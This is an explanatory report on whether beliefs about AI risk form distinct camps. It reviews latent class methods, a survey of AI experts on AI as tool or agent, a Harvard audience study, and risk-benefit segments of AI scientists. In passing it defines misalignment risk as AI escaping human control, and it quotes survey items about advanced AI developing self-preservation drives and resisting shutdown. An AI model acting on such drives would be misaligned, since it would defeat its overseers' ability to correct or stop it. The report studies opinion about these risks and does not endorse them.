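# How beliefs about AI risk cluster: evidence from surveys and forecasting tournaments

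## What it means for beliefs about AI risk to cluster

People who build, study or write about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it is. Some expect future systems to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others expect serious but limited harm, and still others think talk of catastrophe is a distraction. Commentators often describe this disagreement as a contest between camps. For example, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported that the tech industry had divided into factions over AI's potential harms, while an open letter was calling for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4.

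In this report, a camp is a group whose members share several beliefs and differ clearly from other groups, with few people in between. People might instead differ only in degree along a single scale, such as general worry about AI. Or their opinions might be only loosely related, so that someone's view of one risk does little to predict their view of another.

Descriptions of the camps in the AI debate differ. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) divides people into "doomers", "worriers" and "dismissers" by how worried they are, a scheme its author calls very oversimplified. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* also describes three sides, but it distinguishes one of them, the "pragmatists", by what they worry about most, which is AI and power. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, on Schneier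 on Security, contrasts "doomsayers", who look to the far future, with "reformers", who care about harms already under way, such as racist policing. So "camp" sometimes refers to how worried people are and sometimes to what they worry about, and evidence that people cluster in one of these ways doesn't show that they cluster in the other.

### Three risks

Commentators who sort people by what they worry about mostly use three categories of risk. Misalignment risk is the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and escape human control. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance by building a weapon. Power concentration risk is the risk that AI gives a few people, companies or states lasting control over everyone else.

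The first two worries may pull people apart, because an aligned system does what someone wants, and that person may want to do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A person who fears rogue machines and a person who fears malicious users could therefore want different research done. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard both risks as severe, so the same person can hold both worries even when the remedies conflict.

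The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups risks by the measures that would reduce them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, with no separate category for power concentration. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, lists "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power", and so treats a seizure of power as a kind of misuse. But power could also concentrate without a coup. *New 80k problem profile*, which introduces an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how automation could lower the value of human labour and let small groups command large AI workforces. A respondent who worries about this might tick "misuse", "power concentration" or neither, depending on how the researcher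 defined the categories.

### Medians, correlations and types

The claim that beliefs about AI risk cluster can mean that two groups have different medians. Testing this takes only one question and a record of each respondent's group. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced such a split between domain experts, recruited for their knowledge of a particular risk, and superforecasters, generalists chosen for their record of accurate short-term predictions. Groups with different medians can still overlap a great deal. If one group's estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 60% and another's from 20% to 80%, the medians are 30% and 50%, but two thirds of each group's estimates fall between 20% and 60%.

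Clustering can also mean that two beliefs correlate across people, for example when those who worry more about misalignment also tend to worry more about misuse. Measuring this requires both answers from the same individuals, because published totals don't show who gave which answers. If half of a sample fears misalignment and half fears misuse, the two halves could be the same people or entirely different people. The sign of the correlation also matters, since a general worry about AI would raise the correlation, while rival camps formed around the two risks would lower it.

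Clustering can also mean that people fall into discrete types, as talk of "camps" implies. Showing this requires asking the same people several questions, sampling enough people to detect a gap between groups if there is one, and testing whether discrete types fit the answers better than a continuum does. Even a strong correlation does not establish types, as the arithmetic below shows.

### A worked example

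In a hypothetical population, each person has a level of concern, *c*, and these levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1. When asked whether they worry about various risks, each person says yes to each question with probability *c*. This population has no distinct types, because there are people at every level of concern.

Half of all answers will be yes, so the variance of a single answer is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The covariance between any two answers equals the variance of *c*, which is 1/12 for an even spread. The correlation is therefore (1/12) ÷ (1/4) = 1/3.

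A population could instead consist of two distinct types. Half are calm and say yes 21% of the time, and the other half are worried and say yes 79% of the time. (The exact probabilities are 1/2 ± 1/√12.) As before, the average yes-probability is one half, the variance of the yes-probabilities is 1/12, and any two answers correlate at 1/3. Answers to only two questions therefore couldn't distinguish these populations, even with a million respondents.

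A third question does not help. In both populations a quarter of people say yes to none of the three, a quarter to one, a quarter to two and a quarter to all of them. Only with a fourth question do the predictions come apart, and then not by much:

| Number of yes answers out of four | Even spread, no types | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 19.4% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 16.7% |
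| 3 | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 19.4% |

The best evidence for two types of respondents is a dip in the middle of the distribution, where there are fewer respondents. A researcher using a standard chi-squared test would need about 1,100 respondents to distinguish the two candidate populations four times out of five, even with both specified exactly in advance.

In general, a researcher who asks *m* yes/no questions can recover only the first *m* moments of the distribution of yes-probabilities (its mean, spread, skew and so on). Ye and Bickel (2021) note in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* that an unlimited sample does not change this. The two populations above share their first three moments, so three questions cannot distinguish them. Asking more questions helps. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) gives a method whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* when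 each person answers *t* questions.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) sets out the standard result that three yes/no judgements are enough to identify a mixture of two types. The result assumes that there are two types, so it cannot rule out that there are none.

Asking a few more questions can rule out this particular pair of types, but not types in general. With five questions, three types can reproduce the evenly spread population exactly: 28% of people who say yes 11% of the time, 44% who say yes half the time, and 28% who say yes 89% of the time. A researcher would be very tempted to name them the unconcerned, the moderates and the alarmed. With nine questions, five types can reproduce the same population exactly.

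### Latent class analysis

Researchers usually look for types in survey answers with latent class analysis, a statistical method that explains the answers by sorting respondents into a small number of unobserved groups. They infer who belongs to each group from the pattern of answers. According to *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* (Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues, 2025), the goal is to find the smallest number of classes that can explain how the answers relate to one another.

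Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, who applied the method to the US public, use the standard formula. The probability that a person gives a particular set of answers *y*₁ to *y*_J is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_J)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{J}\rho_{j,y_j,k}$$

where *K* is the number of classes, *J* the number of questions, π_k the share of the population in class *k*, and ρ the probability that a member of class *k* gives that answer to question *j*. For the calm and worried types, the chance of three yes answers is 1/2 × 0.21³ + 1/2 × 0.79³, or about 0.25. Once the researcher has estimated the shares and probabilities, each respondent gets a probability of belonging to each class: 82% for one, perhaps, and 10% and 8% for two others.

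The multiplication inside each class assumes local independence, which means that once you know a person's class, their answer to one question gives you no further information about their answer to another. If members of a class still differ in degree, the more worried members will give more worried answers throughout, so answers within the class will stay correlated. A standard latent class model can account for that correlation only by adding classes. *Mixture of Latent Trait Analyzers for Model-Based Clustering of Categorical Data* (2013) therefore warns that the estimated classes may not correspond to groups in the population. It proposes a model that combines classes with a continuous scale within each class. This model fitted data from a US survey on long-term care and from US voting much better than either classes or a scale alone.

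### How many classes?

The researcher has to choose *K*. The normal procedure is to fit one class, then two, then three, and compare the results. The most common yardstick is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\ell+p\ln n$$

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits, *p* is the number of quantities to estimate, and *n* is the number of respondents. The second term penalizes complexity. With nine yes/no questions, an extra class adds ten quantities to estimate, so in a sample of 1,000 people −2ℓ has to fall by more than 69 points to justify the extra class.

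Researchers also report entropy, which summarises how confidently the model assigns people to classes:

$$E=1-\frac{-\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\hat p_{ik}\ln \hat p_{ik}}{n\ln K}$$

where *p̂*_ik is the estimated probability that person *i* belongs to class *k*. A value of 1 means certainty about everyone and 0 means pure guesswork. Rafe and colleagues follow the convention that 0.80 or more counts as clear classification, and they also require every class to hold at least 5% of the sample, since tiny classes are often unreliable.

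High entropy, which means that a model assigns most people to classes with confidence, is weaker evidence of clustering than it appears. If a survey asks enough questions, a two-class model will confidently classify nearly everyone in an evenly spread population, even though no gap separates the two classes. Only people close to the midpoint will be hard to classify.

The criteria for choosing the number of classes also often disagree. In *Multiple Risk in Pregnancy*, a study that sorted pregnant women by their patterns of risk, BIC favoured three classes, one likelihood-ratio test favoured two and another favoured four. Sorgente and colleagues call the choice "a critical but subjective decision" and add that in practice there is no one true model. *Sex/gender differences in individual and joint trajectories of common mental health symptoms* points out that if the classes are just a convenient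 way to divide a continuous distribution, no number of classes is correct, and the choice depends on the purpose.

### Classes that differ only in level

The number of classes is a poor guide to whether camps exist, and it is better to look at how the classes differ across risks. If class A worries more than class B about every risk on the list, and B more than C, then the three can be ranked by overall concern, and the class labels are a coarse measure of it. If camps have formed around misalignment and misuse, one class should worry more about misalignment than another does, but less about misuse.

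Classes found in survey or clinical data can mostly reflect different levels of a single trait. *Data-driven subtypes of major depressive disorder* reviewed ten studies that had sorted a total of 3,270 patients into classes by their symptoms. Of 71 significant differences between classes on single symptoms, 62 followed overall severity, so the subtypes were mostly milder and worse cases of the same thing. The nine exceptions all involved bodily symptoms such as fatigue and disturbed sleep, and all came from the two largest samples. *What is associated with openness to integrated sport among school-aged youth*, a Hungarian study of young people with disabilities, reported the same problem using a method closely related to latent class analysis. BIC kept improving up to six groups, but from four groups onwards the extra groups only subdivided a single scale of severity. The researchers kept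 three groups and described them as convenient cuts in a broadly one-dimensional set of measures.

The inference can fail in both directions. The calm and worried types in the worked example differ only in level, yet they are real types by construction. Crossing profiles rule out a single scale, but two continuous scales (worry about machines and worry about the people who use them, for instance) would produce them just as well as camps would. Stamovlasis, Vaiopoulou and colleagues (2025) note in *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* that many continuous models have statistically equivalent class models, so good fit doesn't settle whether types exist. They use taxometric analysis, which tests this more directly. The researcher simulates one dataset with types and one without, each matched to the real data, and scores which of the two the real data resemble more. Scores run from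 0 to 1. Those above 0.5 favour types and those below 0.5 favour a continuum, but scores between 0.4 and 0.6 are ambiguous. The method calls for at least 300 respondents.

Classes that differ only in how highly they rate the risks overall are therefore evidence that beliefs lie on a continuum. This evidence is fairly strong when the ratings of every listed risk rise and fall together, but it is not proof.

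### Who answered, and what they were asked

These statistical methods can't make up for poor answers, and their results depend first on who was sampled. People who attend AI safety conferences, authors at machine learning conferences and members of the public could each have beliefs that are structured differently, so a finding about one group can't be assumed to hold for the others.

Uneven response rates can also make a continuum of opinion look like two camps. Suppose a population divides equally into people with low, middling and high concern about AI risk. If 30% of the low and high groups answer a survey, but only 10% of the middle group do because the subject interests them less, the middle group will make up a third of the population but only a seventh of the respondents.

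Wording matters because "human extinction" and "very bad outcomes" are different questions, but people can also give patterned answers to questions that have no meaning. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* gave people a set of meaningless items and found that the answers still had the internal consistency expected of a proper scale. A single continuous trait best fitted the answers to a genuine extraversion questionnaire, while three latent classes best fitted the answers to the meaningless items. Tidy classes can therefore come from the way people use an answer scale, even when no beliefs lie behind the answers.

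Finally, it matters whether the researchers found the groups in their data or recruited them. A tournament that enrols domain experts and superforecasters will have two groups whatever its participants believe, and a project that invites sceptics to argue with people who are concerned has chosen participants who disagree. Differences between such groups can be real and interesting, but they don't show how many people hold views in between. If researchers instead survey AI experts in general and then look for viewpoints in their answers, such as AI as a tool or AI as an agent, people with intermediate views at least have a chance of being included.

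## A survey of 111 AI experts on AI as tool or agent

In 2025 Severin Field published a survey of 111 AI experts. Field concluded that experts "cluster into two viewpoints", seeing AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Field also suggested that scepticism about AI risk comes more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it.

Field emailed 1,090 people and estimated that about 10% responded, but some respondents heard about the survey in other ways, so the rate is uncertain. Participants needed either a master's-level understanding of machine learning or a year of relevant work experience. About two thirds were academics, and the rest were industry staff, AI safety researchers and a few others. Because the response rate was so low, people who already had opinions about AI safety may well be overrepresented, as Field acknowledges.

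The survey mainly asked respondents to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to arguments for existential risk, then turned the nine most common into statements. Respondents also rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, and said how soon they wanted AGI built.

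None of the nine statements mentions misuse or the concentration of power. The survey could therefore show how much respondents worried about runaway AI, but not whether a group of them worried instead about the people who control AI. Some respondents seem to hold that view. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another pointed to slow structural harms such as rising inequality.

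### Two clusters of statements

Field's main evidence for the two viewpoints is a network diagram. It has one dot for each of the nine statements and a tenth for the preferred timing of AGI. A line joins two dots if the answers have a statistically significant correlation of at least .25, positive or negative. Field identified the two viewpoints by looking at the diagram, without using a clustering algorithm or latent class analysis.

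Three "tool" statements correlate positively with one another: that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave. The "agent" statements are that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who want AGI sooner tend to agree more with the tool statements.

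A single scale of concern would produce the same picture as Field's diagram. If each answer correlated with a respondent's level of concern at +.5 or −.5, any two answers would correlate at .25 in size, exactly Field's cutoff for drawing a line, and the diagram would show one cluster of statements expressing low concern and another expressing high concern. If Field had asked whether catastrophic risks are *understated*, that statement would probably have landed in the other cluster, without anyone having changed their mind. Chance is probably not a problem, because ten statements make 45 pairs, and a sample of about 80 people would produce only roughly one line if all the answers were unrelated.

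The diagram therefore shows that statements cluster, which is weaker than showing that people do. Knowing how many respondents hold a mixture of tool and agent beliefs would help show whether people cluster.

In Field's survey, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both, even though Field uses the first statement to define the tool viewpoint and the second to define the agent viewpoint. By the same arithmetic, at least 14% thought both that future AIs will be tools without goals and that researchers should be concerned. The true overlaps could be much larger. Someone can consistently think that a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to take it seriously, but that combination fits poorly with a theory of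 two camps.

The spread of the answers is also evidence against extreme polarisation. If half the respondents had strongly agreed with a statement and half had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation would be 2, and an even spread over the five options would give 1.41. The standard deviations for the nine statements are between 1.03 and 1.32. This doesn't rule out a milder split, because an even split between "agree" and "disagree" would give a standard deviation of only 1.

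Of the respondents, 23% wanted AGI built as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. These preferences line up with beliefs. People who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on whether we can always turn AIs off, while those who wanted it never built averaged 1.8.

### What the professional groups disagree about

If the two viewpoints divided the field, one would expect safety researchers to differ from everyone else on whether AI will behave like an agent. The average ratings only partly bear this out:

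| Statement | All: share agreeing | Safety researchers: mean | Academics: mean | Industry: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
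| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The biggest disagreement is over whether catastrophic risks are overstated, where safety researchers score 1.7 points below academics and 2 points below people in industry. Safety researchers are also far less confident about turning AIs off. But the three groups are within 0.36 points of one another on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, which is about the closest question in the survey to whether AI is an agent. Safety researchers also only mildly disagree that future AIs will be tools without goals, averaging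 2.57 where 3 is neutral.

In these results, professional groups disagree more about how much harm AI could do, and whether humans could intervene, than about whether AI is a tool or an agent. Someone can expect an advanced AI to resist being shut down and also expect its operators to shut it down anyway.

A few other ratings don't fit a neat opposition either. Industry respondents were the most inclined to call the risks overstated but also the least inclined to say that safety work wastes time. Safety researchers rated the statement about moral patients (beings whose welfare matters for its own sake) a full point higher than the others did, although Field describes support for it as similar across groups.

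These results need caution because the safety group is so small. All nine of its averages are multiples of one seventh, rounded to two decimals (1.57 is 11/7 and 3.71 is 26/7, for example). This suggests that about seven safety researchers rated the statements, although Field's chart of AGI preferences gives a group size of ten. The other groups' rounded averages suggest about 14 people in industry and 55 academics, and the overall figures fit a total of about 83 respondents.

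The gap between safety researchers and academics on self-preservation drives is less than one standard error, so the true gap could easily be zero or much larger than measured. The gap on whether risks are overstated is about three and a half standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance, but both comparisons rest on seven people who chose to answer an email about AI.

### Familiarity with safety concepts

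Respondents rated their familiarity with each concept on a five-step scale: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, know it well. The safety concepts were:

- the AI alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests;
- scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people;
- instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources;
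- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

A third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, 63% for instrumental convergence, and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition.

Field's abstract misstates one of these results. It says that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. The 63% counted as unfamiliar include any who chose "heard of it". The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

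Although 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI. At least 14% must therefore have accepted something close to its conclusion without being familiar with the term. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with a standard machine learning term, as 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook principle of choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data.

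Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence were slightly less likely to agree that AI risks are overstated, with a correlation of −.23. Familiarity explains only about 5% of the variance in agreement, so it is a poor predictor of an expert's view. With a sample of 83, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −.42 to −.02. The strongest correlation Field reports between a safety concept and a belief is −.30, between familiarity with instrumental convergence and confidence in the off switch, which corresponds to 9% of the variance.

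Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. These percentages are consistent with 3 of 20 people and 26 of 63. All seven safety researchers were probably among the 20, and their average response of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. Excluding them would leave 3 of 13, or 23%. That is still below 41%, but 13 people are too few to support much of a conclusion about the gap.

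### Three explanations for the correlation

Field favours the view that knowledge raises concern. On this view, many sceptics have only seen caricatures of the argument, such as killer robots from films, and would worry more if they read the technical work. That is plausible for some people, but concern could also lead people to read. Someone already frightened by AI has much more reason to look up "scalable oversight" than someone who thinks the topic is silly.

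Alternatively, a few safety researchers may account for most of the correlation. They know the vocabulary from their job, and they are worried, perhaps because worried people choose that job. If so, familiarity might be unrelated to concern among the other 90% of respondents.

A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose familiarity and belief are completely unrelated among safety researchers, and also unrelated among everyone else. If safety researchers make up a share *p* of the sample, and differ from the rest by *d*_f standard deviations in familiarity and *d*_b in belief, the correlation in the whole sample is

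$$r = p(1-p)\,d_f\,d_b$$

Seven of the 83 respondents were safety researchers, so *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.077, where *p* is their share of the sample. Their agreement that risks are overstated was 1.43 standard deviations below that of the rest. Their lead in familiarity with instrumental convergence is less certain, but two standard deviations is a reasonable guess if nearly all of them knew the term well. These figures give a correlation between familiarity and agreement of 0.077 × 2 × −1.43, or −.22, close to the −.23 that Field reported.

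| Belief | Reported correlation with familiarity | Correlation from seven safety researchers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | −.19 | −.08 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | −.23 | −.22 |
| We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | −.30 | −.19 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | +.17 | +.05 |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | +.09 | +.12 |

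Seven people could therefore account for the whole link between familiarity and thinking the risks overstated. They don't fully account for the links between familiarity and the technical beliefs about goals, off switches and self-preservation, where a correlation of about .11 remains unexplained in each case. This remainder might reflect a real effect of knowledge on technical beliefs, but it is also about one standard error in a sample this size. Recomputing the correlations without the safety researchers would be a much better test than this reconstruction.

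Familiarity with the alignment problem has almost no relationship with any of the five beliefs (correlations between −.12 and +.04), which counts against the idea that knowledge raises concern. Among the experts, 47% knew the problem well or fairly well and 33% barely knew it, so universal familiarity doesn't explain the weak correlations. A defender of Field's view could reply that many people know the problem only superficially, and that only familiarity with more specialised concepts indicates real reading. That's fair, but those concepts are also the ones that would identify members of the safety community.

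The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts, which complicates the idea that unfamiliarity with safety research explains scepticism. The same reasoning would imply that unfamiliarity with machine learning explains concern, and a correlation alone doesn't establish either explanation.

### The reading experiment

Field's survey also included a randomised experiment, which is better suited to showing whether exposure changes minds. Each participant read a short passage and rated the nine statements before and after. The passage was one of the following:

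- an explanation of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, apparently from "Of Myths and Moonshine", which also appears in the reading list of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*;
- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warns about other technologies;
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, chosen for its vivid scenario of the near future;
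- an article from the magazine *WIRED* on blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as the control because it mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern after they read the texts, but Field found no statistically significant effect and no clear difference between them.

Field reads this resistance to persuasion as support for "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews". That seems too strong. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one text and the control only if the effect on final ratings were about a full point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's ratings before and after the reading helps, but even if the two correlated at .8, the effect would have to be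 about 0.6 points. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read would have to be extraordinarily persuasive to shift ratings that much. The experiment is therefore good evidence against very large effects of brief reading, but weak evidence about modest ones. Resistance to persuasion also wouldn't show that there are two camps, because people in the middle of a continuum can resist persuasion too.

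### A public event at Harvard

Opinion did shift after a longer and more intense exposure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, had a 35-minute conversation in which Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and then took questions.

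For the main question, respondents picked one of seven ranges for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and their mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, using the midpoint of each range. Of the 89, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 went up and 6 went down.

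The effect was largest among people who knew least about the topic:

| Prior exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One further person had no prior exposure.)

This seems to fit the idea that learning the arguments raises concern, and raises it less for people who have already heard them. But prior exposure was not significantly correlated with people's estimates before the event, which is evidence against that idea, since attendees who had already heard a great deal were not noticeably more worried than newcomers. Afterwards the correlation was −.25, with more familiar attendees giving *lower* estimates. Field's survey had found a weak relationship in the opposite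 direction.

The choice to attend could explain why worry did not vary much with familiarity before the event. A newcomer who attends an evening talk with that title is probably more worried than the average newcomer, whereas someone who follows the subject closely might come for many reasons. Such selection can hide a relationship that exists in the wider population. The audience was unusual. Before the event, 93% agreed that mitigating extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey that Kestin and Soares cite.

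The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of hearing a persuasive speaker and answering the same question twice. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to give higher answers, although the poll was anonymous. They asked about prior exposure only after the event, when an hour with a specialist could have changed how much people thought they had known. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The surveys covered a single evening, so it is unknown whether anyone's estimate was still higher a month later.

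The shift is a fair description of how people answered that night, but it is weaker evidence about machine learning experts, who were Field's subjects. None of the ten self-described experts at Harvard moved upwards, and two moved down.

### Other studies of exposure

No one seems to have replicated Field's survey so far. The closest thing to evidence about similar people comes from Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to draw experienced machine learning professionals into AI safety research. It held one-on-one calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, and 78% said their first call had accelerated their involvement. This suggests that personal contact can get experts to act, but it relies on self-reports from people who had agreed to a call. It also measures involvement, not belief, and a person who was already worried could become more involved without becoming more worried.

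Among the public, what people hear about AI may matter as much as how much they hear. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, but say that messages about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern about AI. Several of them work in advocacy or communications, and mobilising people is a different aim from changing their estimate of a risk. Still, if they are right, "exposure to AI safety arguments" is too broad a category, and a null result for one text shouldn't count against another.

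Hearing about one AI risk could also make people worry less about another, which would help create rival camps. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three online experiments that showed people different portrayals of AI risk. The experiments had more than 10,000 participants in the US and the UK, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Concern about present harms stayed high even after people had read apocalyptic warnings. At least among the public, then, hearing about extinction doesn't seem to make people who worry about AI's present harms worry only about future ones.

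## Risk and benefit profiles of 2,352 AI scientists

Field asked experts about the dangers of AI but not its benefits, so the results can't distinguish someone who fears AI and sees little use in it from someone who fears it but also expects it to transform medicine. In a 2025 article in the *Journal of Risk Research*, Bao, Calice and Brossard sorted AI scientists and members of the US public into five segments by how much harm and good they expected from AI. The largest segment of scientists, about 41%, expected a lot of both.

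Bao's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the survey in detail. Bao searched a database of academic papers for AI research from 2010 to 2020, then emailed 29,655 corresponding authors at US institutions in March and April 2022. Of these, 2,352 completed at least 80% of the survey, a response rate of 8%. Bao excluded people in the arts and humanities and those who said their work had nothing to do with AI, and analysed the remaining 2,199.

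About 63% of respondents were university faculty and 16.5% worked in industry. Fewer than half were in computer and information science, and 19% were in medical sciences, so many of them probably apply AI to other problems rather than build it. Bao compared people who answered the first email with those who needed reminders, found few differences, and concluded that there was no overt self-selection. This test is weak because the 92% who never answered could differ from both groups.

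### Risk and benefit as separate scales

Bao used a typology from risk communication research that treats perceived risk and perceived benefit as separate scales. A person can be positive (high benefit, low risk), sceptical (low benefit, high risk), ambivalent (high on both) or indifferent (low on both). Bao added an "ambiguous" type for people with middling ratings on both.

A single scale from pessimist to optimist would give ambivalent and indifferent scientists the same score. A scientist who rates both harms and benefits at 6 out of 7 has a net score of zero, as does one who rates both at 2.

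Respondents rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). Bao compared their average ratings with those from an earlier survey of the public:

| Effect of AI | Scientists, 2022 | US public, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| *Benefits* | | |
| Strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Increase national security | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Improve individuals' health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
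| Reduce bias in human decisions | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Help fight terrorism threats | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| *Risks* | | |
| Worsen societal inequalities | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Change what it means to be human | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Displace workers by automating their jobs | 5.0 | 5.1 |

None of these items mentions extinction, losing control of AI or deliberate misuse, so the segments can't show whether scientists are divided over misalignment and misuse. One item comes close to power concentration risk, and scientists rated it the most likely of the five harms.

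### The five segments

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, summarise the segments in the 2025 article. The dissertation had already segmented the same scientists and compared them with the segments that Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Whose AI?*, had found among 2,700 US adults. The two sets of results differ a good deal:

| Segment | Scientists, 2025 article | Public, 2025 article | Scientists, dissertation | Public, dissertation |
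|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% | 23% | none |
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% | 41% | 29% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% | 9% | 8% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% | 21% | 33% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% | 6% | 7% |
| Tepid (slightly more benefit than risk) | none | none | none | 24% |

In the article's figures, scientists and the public disagree much more about AI's benefits than about its risks. The segments that see high benefit, the positive and the ambivalent, make up 61.5% of scientists but only 25.6% of the public. The segments that see high risk, the ambivalent and the sceptical, make up 50.4% and 46.5%. The average ratings in the dissertation show the same pattern, although its two surveys were conducted two years apart.

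The share of ambivalent scientists is the same in both analyses, but the share of sceptics falls by more than half and the ambiguous share triples. Bao segmented the scientists separately from the public in the dissertation and suggested that future studies combine the two samples. The article probably did this, since it uses the same five labels for both groups and its indifferent segment contains only about five scientists, too few for a separate analysis of scientists to detect. Sceptical scientists expected somewhat more benefit from AI than sceptical members of the public did, so many of them may have looked lukewarm rather than sceptical in a combined analysis. The methods also differed, since O'Donovan and colleagues describe the article's as latent profile analysis, a relative of latent class analysis for numerical ratings.

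If sceptical scientists formed a separate camp, a change of method shouldn't halve its size.

### How well the segments fit

Bao chose five classes because that model had the lowest BIC and its classes made theoretical sense. Before fitting the models, Bao reduced each seven-point rating to three categories (unlikely, somewhat likely, and likely or above) and dropped the items on biased decisions and on being human, whose answers tracked both scales. With eight items and three categories, an extra class adds 17 quantities to estimate. In a sample of 2,199, the fifth class must therefore have reduced −2ℓ, the measure of misfit, by more than 131 points to lower the BIC, which is solid evidence that four classes were too few. But Bao doesn't report the other models' BIC or an entropy figure, and didn't compare the class models with one in which people differ by degree.

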